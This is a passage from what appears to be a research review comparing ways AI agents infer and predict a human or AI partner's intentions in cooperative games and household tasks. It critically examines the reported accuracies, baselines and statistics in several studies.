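A paper could truthfully report any of four accuracies for these predictions, from 55.5% down to 23.2%. Even the parameter matching was fairly lenient, because any spoon counted as the right one. Strict scoring cut accuracy on action types by 16 points, or a little over a third, averaged over all models, contexts and roles.

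Splitting the score also shows which part of the prediction improved. When the Llama 8B robot could see its partner, its lenient accuracy on types rose from 31.8% to 36.1%, but its accuracy on parameters given the type fell from 49.4% to 45.5%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy on whole actions rose only from 15.7% to 16.4%. Across the four models, having both kinds of information raised accuracy on types by about 15 points. Accuracy on parameters given the type, which matters more when two agents are trying not to fetch the same cup, rose by only about 5 points for the robot and 2 for the human.

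The choice between lenient and strict scoring can change a conclusion. When Llama 70B had complete knowledge of the house, seeing the partner's state raised its lenient accuracy on types by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, but its strict accuracy fell by 0.3 and 2.8 points. The model got better at recognizing what its partner was doing but not at predicting what came next. Recognition is still useful, because an agent that sees its partner carrying a cup can leave that cup alone. But reporting only the lenient score will overstate how well the agent anticipates its partner.

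Some of the prediction accuracies fall below a rough baseline calculated from the published figures. An agent ends its part of the task by declaring itself done, and from then on "done" is the only correct prediction about it. When DeepSeek had no extra information, about 39% of its robot's predictions came after the human had finished. Always predicting "done" would therefore have been right at least about 39% of the time, whereas DeepSeek was right 27.9% of the time by lenient scoring and 18.7% by strict scoring. The prompt may partly explain this, since it asks for the partner's next action "to make progress towards completing the task".

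This kind of mistake could also explain some of the unfinished work. If an agent expects its partner to keep working when the partner has already finished, it may leave the partner a job that nobody will do. Szlatincsán and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

Skill at prediction was largely separate from skill at completing tasks. DeepSeek completed the most tasks, but its robot was the worst predictor when it had no extra information. Llama 70B came third of four on tasks but was the best predictor when it had both kinds of information.

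### Training an agent to match its partner's reasoning

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained an agent to anticipate its partner instead of instructing it to. Their method, ToM2Vec, starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. During training, one copy plays the partner and writes out its reasoning. At each token, the model produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers from which it computes the next token. ToM2Vec keeps ten of these hidden states: the first, the last, and one from the middle of each of eight chunks of the text.

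The other copy sees only its own view of the game. Before it writes anything, it produces ten vectors of its own, each time feeding its latest hidden state back in as the next input. Training pushes these vectors $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_{10}$ towards the partner's vectors $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ by minimizing

$$1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k, z_k).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when all ten pairs do. The agent gets no reward for making soup. During play it can't see its partner's reasoning, so it produces the ten vectors from its own view. The vectors then form part of its input when it writes its own reasoning and picks an action.

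This may keep several possibilities open. The partner's reasoning is partly random, so in the same situation it might sometimes head for a plate and sometimes for an onion. The vector with the lowest average loss then points somewhere between the two.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to write a summary of its partner's reasoning, which is verbalised intent with extra detail. They also tested several methods that required no training. One prompt told the agent to think about its partner, and another, SimToM, had it first describe the situation from the partner's perspective. *Self-consistency* samples three lines of reasoning and takes the action that most of them lead to. Mu and colleagues' adaptive method estimates the partner's depth of reasoning based on which kind of prediction has worked best so far.

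The table gives each agent's average team score on three Overcooked floor plans, with 30 games on each. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers to questions about the partner.

| Agent | Team score | Partner's belief | Partner's desire | Partner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Prompted to consider the partner | 96.4 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
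| SimToM | 96.7 | 43.7 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Trained to write text | 97.6 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Self-consistency | 98.7 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| Adaptive | 98.9 | 45.7 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| Trained on hidden vectors | 106.7 | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Oracle | 117.7 | – | – | – |

The hidden vectors added 12.0 points, or about three extra soups every five games at 20 points a soup. Training on text added 2.9 points, or about one extra soup every seven games. Based on the published standard errors, the gain from text is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. The evidence that hidden vectors did better than text is much stronger, and the difference was statistically significant on all three floor plans. However, these tests account for variation between games, not for how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the two agents again.

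The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting the inference into words, because the two agents also had different training targets and losses. One learned to match ten vectors taken from the partner's full reasoning, while the other learned to write a summary of that reasoning. The researchers also didn't train an agent to write several weighted guesses, which would have been a fairer test of their claim that language commits an agent to a single estimate.

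Of the games tested, only Overcooked provides strong evidence that hidden vectors beat text. In Hanabi, the untrained agent scored 8.9, the text-trained agent 10.6 and the hidden-vector agent 11.3, but the difference between the two trained agents wasn't significant (p = 0.22). The two also didn't differ significantly in Decrypto, a game about passing coded clues to a teammate. In a negotiation game with several parties, hidden vectors raised the share of successful deals from 62% to 71%. The main text calls this rate significantly higher than every baseline, but the appendix reports that none of the five comparisons reached significance.

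The researchers paired the agent with models it had never trained with, to check that it hadn't just learned to predict a copy of itself. Training raised the team's average score by 17.3 points when the partner was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and by about 8 points when it was the small model Gemma 4. So what the agent learned also helps with other language models, though nobody has tried it with people.

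It is harder to tell whether the agent learned about its partner or only got better at cooking. The partner's reasoning is largely about the kitchen they share, so learning to match it could also improve the agent's own plans. As a partial check, the researchers computed the vectors from a false context, such as one in which the partner was trying to sabotage the team. The vectors from the true context made the partner's real reasoning easiest to predict in 98.6% of cases. This shows that the vectors depend on the partner's situation and aims, but not that this dependence raised the team's score. A more direct test would replace the vectors during play with ones from another moment of the game and measure how far the score falls.

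### How much the oracle can establish

The oracle agent received its partner's actual next action and intent, which the program took from the partner's next turn. Its team averaged 117.7 points, 23.0 more than the untrained agent's team. By that measure, the hidden vectors produced about half of the possible gain and text about an eighth.

The 23 points are roughly the most this agent could gain from this information. An agent that played the same way but had to infer the information would be unlikely to do better. A more skilled agent might gain more. In the repeated games that Riemer and colleagues studied, a model that knew the other player's next move didn't always choose the winning reply. The oracle also supplied the action and the intent together, so we can't tell from its score which was more useful.

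Some of those 23 points may be impossible for any predictor to gain. The researchers set the partner to choose its words, and therefore its actions, partly at random. If the partner would go for a plate 60% of the time and an onion 40% of the time in a given situation, a predictor can at best infer those probabilities. The oracle has access to the partner's actual choice, which nothing in the history could have revealed.

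A further condition would separate the two. The experimenter could rerun the partner's next turn several times from the same situation and give the agent one of these alternative turns, or the share of each action among them, instead of the real one. The score would then approximate the value of knowing the partner's tendencies perfectly. The gap between that score and 117.7 would be the value of also knowing which action the partner happened to take.

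### Better answers about the partner and better play

For the last three columns of the table, the researchers paused games at sampled moments and asked each agent multiple-choice questions, 300 of each kind. The belief question is about what the partner thinks the agent itself is trying to do. The desire question is about the partner's intent, with options such as picking up a plate or serving a dish. Each question has six options, which for the action question are the game's six actions.

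With the number of options equal, intents were no easier than actions. Six of the seven agents did slightly better on actions, by 1.3 to 3.3 points, and the adaptive agent did 0.3 points better on intents. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these differences mean little, but there is no sign of the large advantage for intents that some studies report. Some options may still have been more common than others, and the paper gives the score for random guessing (16.7%) but no majority baseline. The questions about intents and actions were also separate, so the results don't show whether stating the intent first would have improved the answers about actions.

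The agent trained on hidden vectors gave the most correct answers to all three questions, but it led the text-trained agent by only 3.0 points on desires and 2.7 on actions. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of such a gap would be about 4 points. The researchers report no significance tests for these questions. The team scores differ clearly, by 9.1 points. The vectors may help in a way that a six-option question can't measure, such as by letting the agent consider two possibilities at once, or the training may have improved the agent's own cooking.

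Self-consistency, in which the agent thinks three times before acting, is a useful comparison because it changes how the agent decides without adding a model of the partner. It was 3.6 points worse than text training at predicting actions and 4.6 points worse on desires, but its team scored 1.1 points higher. All three differences could be due to chance. The text-trained agent's apparently better understanding of its partner brought no visible advantage in play over self-consistency.

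How an agent uses its estimate of its partner can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared two language-model agents in a more elaborate cooking game, with artificial partners that each preferred certain jobs. In an open kitchen, the agents identified their partner's current skill 79% and 78% of the time. Only the first agent interrupted its own work when the partner's movements contradicted its estimate. Its belief-action gap was about half as large as the second agent's (0.20 against 0.41), and it duplicated its partner's work half as often.

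Those two agents differed in other ways too, so the researchers also tested the first one with parts removed. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, it scored 1,080 with no estimate of its partner's skill, 1,190 with the estimate only in its prompt, 1,405 with the estimate used only to decide when to stop and replan, and 1,533 with both uses. Scores varied widely from game to game, but using the estimate only for replanning decisions scored higher than using it only in the prompt in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, and tied in one.

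An agent with the estimate in its prompt got much the same benefit by replanning every ten steps, scoring 1,490 in the same kitchen. But it replanned 43 times a game, while the agent that replanned only when its partner did something unexpected did so twice.

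## Studies in which the partner speaks

The housework agents couldn't send each other messages, so each had to learn about its partner by watching. A partner who speaks can supply information that watching wouldn't reveal. In a scenario that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote for their assistant, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant can tell from the request which items to bring, and from the plates that the person needs three of each.

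Studies with a speaking partner usually compare an agent that uses the partner's words and actions with one that uses actions alone. The agent with the words tends to do better, but this doesn't show that inferring intent beats direct prediction, because a direct predictor could use the same words. To separate the effect of the words from that of inferring intent, an experimenter needs four agents, one for each combination of having the words or not and inferring an intent or not. FISER was at least compared with a direct network that received the same request.

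### How CLIPS interprets an instruction

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their assistant, CLIPS, mainly in the game of doors, keys and gems that Saad and colleagues later adapted for Tomcat. In the CLIPS version, the person might want any one of four gems.

For each gem, CLIPS computes how the person and the assistant could sensibly divide the work of reaching it. It assumes that the person has one of these joint plans in mind, follows it with occasional mistakes, and speaks to communicate part of it.

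To score an instruction under a plan, CLIPS lists the plan's important actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and forms possible commands from up to three of them. A language model sees 18 examples of commands put into ordinary English and then gives the probability of the person's exact words for each command. If $u$ is the instruction, $\pi$ the plan and $c$ a command, the score is

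$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi).$$

The language model only estimates how likely someone would be to word a given command that way. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal, based on both their words and their moves. It leaves out its own moves because, if it has stood still so far, it might otherwise infer that the person wants a gem they can get without help.

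In one scenario the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS infers that they want Key 2 to reach the yellow gem. The table illustrates this inference with invented probabilities. The plans for the yellow and blue gems both need a red key, and the person has been walking towards the yellow gem.

| Gem | Starting belief | Probability of the words | Probability of the moves | Final belief |
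|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The words alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 0.48, and the moves alone would give yellow 0.46. Together they give it 0.83.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the fewest expected remaining steps, averaging over all the gems and weighting each by the probability that the person wants it. Suppose Key 2 is the right one for the yellow gem and Key 1 for the blue. The pair needs 10 more steps with the right key, 18 with the wrong one, and 15 with either key if the person wants the red or green gem. The expected number of steps is about 11 for fetching Key 2 and about 17 for fetching Key 1, so CLIPS fetches Key 2.

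With this rule, CLIPS can help well even when the person's goal stays unclear. In another scenario, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without determining which gem the person wants.

### What the words added

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem game. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal; guessing would give 0.25. Precision is the share of the help a method chose that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that it chose. The last column shows the length of the resulting plan compared with CLIPS's plan.

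| Method | True goal | Precision | Recall | Relative plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction following | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

The words made a large difference. In 25 household problems, the true goal got a probability of 0.63 with words and actions together, 0.37 with words only and 0.25 with actions only. But the size of the gain depends on how the researchers wrote the problems. They allowed only one instruction per gem problem because more would have made the goal obvious, and an assistant that sees only a few moves before it has to help can't learn much from those moves.

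Comparing the words-only version of CLIPS with the literal assistant is more relevant to the two routes. Both ignored the person's moves, but the literal assistant looked for a command that fitted the words without considering which gem the person wanted. The figures in the table are for its better version, which carried out the command in the most efficient way. Inferring a goal raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90 and shortened the plans. In the household problems, it shortened the plans from 1.48 to 1.33 times the length of CLIPS's, but precision fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.59. Both assistants had the same instruction, so extra words can't explain these differences. However, CLIPS also had a planner that worked out which actions each goal would call for, and the comparison concerns the assistant's choice of help, not its prediction of the person's next action.

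GPT-4V received the same instruction as CLIPS and a picture of the final moment, but it identified the goal barely more often than guessing would. It had to read the map from the picture, whereas CLIPS had an exact description of it. GPT-4o, a slightly later model given worked examples in the prompt, identified 17 of 20 intents in Saad and colleagues' version of the game, so GPT-4V's score is a poor guide to what language models can infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report plan lengths for GPT-4V.

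The plan lengths come from a simulated person who followed a sensible joint plan while the assistant seemed to be helping. CLIPS assumes people behave in much this way, so its advantage would probably be smaller with real people who wander off or change their minds.

### Agreeing with observers and being right

An earlier version of the method modeled an onlooker who watches a person and a robot work together. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, compared its guesses with those of 120 people, half of whom saw the instruction. Each person watched ten of 20 animated scenes and marked the gems they thought likely at four or five points in each. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.96 with the average judgments of people who saw the instruction.

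This correlation measures how closely the model's guesses match those of onlookers, who can be wrong about what a speaker wants. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal at the first, middle and last of these points.

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
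| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

At the start of a scene with no instruction, the model and the people agreed almost perfectly because both were guessing. A high correlation is also easier to reach than it sounds, since the version of the model that did not use the instruction still correlated at 0.87 with people who had read it.

The model also inferred the true goal well, slightly better than people did on average. But the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and produced the moves with a planner and some hand editing, so the "speaker" mostly spoke and acted as the model assumes. If a real speaker asked for the wrong key by mistake, the model and the onlookers would probably make the same wrong guess. Their guesses would still correlate highly, but accuracy would fall.

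The table also shows that the instruction helped most at the start of the scene, when it more than doubled the probability the model gave to the true goal. By the end it made almost no difference, because the moves had already revealed the goal.

### Asking when the words aren't enough

CLIPS needs a list of possible goals and can't ask questions. BALI, the cooking robot by Ghose and colleagues that makes up its own list of candidate dishes, can do so. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, where $p(g)$ is the probability of dish $g$. With $n$ candidates, it asks a question when

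$$H > C(t)\,\log n.$$

Here $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Since $\log n$ is the highest possible entropy for $n$ dishes, the robot asks when its entropy, as a share of that maximum, exceeds $C(t)$. With four equally likely dishes, the share is 1. If one dish has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the share is 0.42, so the robot would not ask if $C(t)$ were 0.5. When it asks, it picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

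Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which a cook stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one of 30 recipes that fitted both. The robot had no list of the recipes. One of the methods it was compared with, GOOD, infers goals from conversation alone.

| System | Right dish as top guess | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each action from the preferences | 56.4% | 13.1 |
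| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, it named the right dish only slightly more often than GOOD but wasted far fewer steps. One likely reason is that it looks a few steps ahead and favors actions that suit several candidate dishes. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD. Asking about two questions per session on average raised intent accuracy by nearly 18 points but saved less than one further step. With a larger language model, accuracy reached 78.9% and extra steps fell to 3.1.

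Some of the accuracy figures that Ghose and colleagues report are inconsistent. With questions, the robot's last wrong guess came on average 6% to 7% of the way through a session. If every later guess was right, accuracy should have been above 90%, but the reported accuracy is 75% to 79%. The step counts don't depend on the accuracy figures.

Like the instructions to CLIPS, the answers are extra information from the partner. The simulated cook also made no mistakes and never switched dishes. Ghose and colleagues tested a real robot arm with three people from their research group, and it took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. In one trial, the person asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before the person had fetched all the ingredients.

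### Translating messages into moves

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) tested whether inferring intents is more accurate than predicting actions, and then tried their agent with people. They used *Gnomes at Night*, a board game in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze. Only one player sees the treasure. Each sees a different set of walls, so a move open to one player may be blocked for the other.

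Their agent uses GPT-3.5 to translate each message into one of nine "intent flags". Five are moves (right, up, left, down or stay), and the others are accept, reject, inquiry and none. For example, "Can you move left by one step?" becomes "left". In this report's terms, a flag like this is closer to a requested action than to an intent such as "get round the long wall".

A planner then simulates many ways the game could continue and picks a move. A requested move only breaks ties between moves that the planner rates equally. If the person rejects the agent's suggested move by writing that a wall blocks it, the agent records this and stops planning for the person to move that way from that square.

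To test the claim about accuracy, the researchers took 286 conversation snippets from two-person games, labeled each with a flag by hand, and noted the next move. They used 10% as examples in the prompt and tested GPT-3.5 on the rest. It named the right flag 74.32% of the time and the right next move 53.31% of the time, which correspond to 191 and 137 correct answers out of 257. The 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is at most about 5 points if the snippets are independent.

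The two figures are hard to compare because they measure accuracy on different questions. An annotator chose the flag by reading the conversation, so naming it mostly requires reading comprehension. The next move also depends on the position of the token and the walls around it, neither of which the prompt included. When a player asks for a move to the right and the other player sees a wall there, "right" is the correct flag but the wrong prediction of the move. Chen, Fried and Topcu do not report a majority baseline for either question or the level of agreement between annotators.

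The researchers conclude that the result justifies using flags as a step between language and planning. The design may be sensible, because the planner has information about the walls and can select a response to a request. But the test never used a flag to predict a move. The researchers could try this in a simple way with the same data by having the model infer the flag, predicting that the next move will be the one requested, and comparing the accuracy of those predictions with 53.31%.

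### Talking agents and mute agents

For the trial, the researchers recruited 150 people online. Each played with another person, the talking agent, or a mute agent that used the same planner, for up to five rounds. Teams with the talking agent took fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.05). The paper charts median turns but doesn't state the size of the difference. Its test treats the 630 rounds as independent, although most people played several, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

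Drop-out may have hidden part of the talking agent's benefit. With the mute agent, 28 of the 48 first-round players played the fifth round, compared with 39 of 45 with the talking agent. If the people who struggled most were more likely to quit, the mute agent's results in later rounds look better than they would have if everyone had stayed.

People weren't more satisfied with the agent that talked than with the mute one. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 2.83 with the talking agent, 3.22 with the mute one and 4.45 with another person. The difference between the two agents wasn't significant. Chen, Fried and Topcu suggest that people expect more of an agent that can talk.

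It's also unclear whether the messages helped the person or the agent. The talking agent told people about walls on its side and answered their questions, sending about twice as many messages as they did. Teams may have saved turns because the person understood the maze better rather than because the agent understood the person. Testing an agent that could send messages but not read them would separate these explanations.

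The exception was the fifth round, in which a long wall cut off the treasure. Pairs of people did much better in that round than either kind of mixed team, probably because players needed to agree on a route and the flags covered only one step.

A follow-up by the same group, *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2024), lets players take several steps before handing over control and communicate by marking a whole path instead of writing. It also shows both players the goal from the start, to focus on coordination. The new agent learns about the person's walls from what the person does rather than what they say. In the first study, the agent had recorded some walls that didn't exist, possibly because people made mistakes or GPT-3.5 misread them. A move is harder to misread, because if the person moves the token to the right, there is no wall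 in the way.

Eighteen people played with three agents. They reached the goal in 38.89% of games with a simple rule-based agent, 51.85% with the earlier one-step method and 57.41% with the multi-step method. These percentages match 21, 28 and 31 successes in 54 games per agent. The multi-step method's three extra successes over the one-step method are too few to show that longer intents help. A marked path also gives the agent more information than a single requested step.

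### A kitchen where only the partner model changes

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to having all four agents. People made burgers in real time with an agent run by GPT-4o mini. In one version, a theory-of-mind module regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt. The other version lacked this module but still based its decisions on the history of the game and any messages. Each person played three games with each version and wasn't told how the versions differed.

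The researchers also split people into four groups according to who could send messages. People clicked buttons such as "We need beef" to send messages, while the agent could write up to ten words. The table shows the average of each person's best score for the 68 people with valid data.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
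| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Within each row, both agents had access to the same words, so comparing them isolates the module's effect better than comparing an agent with words to one without. The module made no significant difference to the score. The average change across all 68 people was about −0.2 points, while the lowest-scoring burger was worth 15 points.

The module didn't help the teams score more, but people agreed more strongly that the agent with the module understood them. The effect was small but significant (about a third of a standard deviation). Many people judged this by whether the agent did complementary jobs instead of repeating theirs. The agent's share of the work also rose by two percentage points. An evaluation based on questionnaires would have favored the module despite the lack of improvement in scores.

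Teams in which both the person and the agent could send messages scored lowest, about 15 points below teams with no messages. They also had more failures, such as missed orders and pan fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages. Nearly everyone who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, so typing or clicking can't have taken much time. Many people said that the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking and that they watched its movements instead. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so differences in skill between the groups may account for some of the gap.

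The module had looked more promising with an artificial teammate that followed fixed rules. Over ten games in each condition, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. If the difference is real, it may have disappeared with human teammates because people, unlike a rule-based teammate, adapt to whichever agent they get.

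The null result also provides little evidence about inferring a partner's current intent. The module updated its description every 75 steps of a 500-step game, and the printed example describes habits, such as that the person "appears to prioritize completing orders with the least remaining time". The agent can't learn from this which burger the person is making now.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) got a better result in an early study of a robot that watched a silent partner. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, they found that goal inference improved both the team's performance and people's perception of it. The robot used Bayes' rule to predict the person's next goal from their ongoing motion, and replanned its own actions in real time.

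The two designs differ in more than whether the partner could speak. The robot in Liu, Hamrick and colleagues' study inferred a specific goal while the person was still moving towards it, early enough to choose a different goal for itself. The kitchen agent had a general description that could be up to 75 steps old. The robot's gain also came from inference and replanning together, and Goel and colleagues' experiments suggest that the replanning can matter at least as much as the inference. A kitchen agent more comparable to the robot would update its guess about the current burger after every move and switch jobs as soon as the guess changed.
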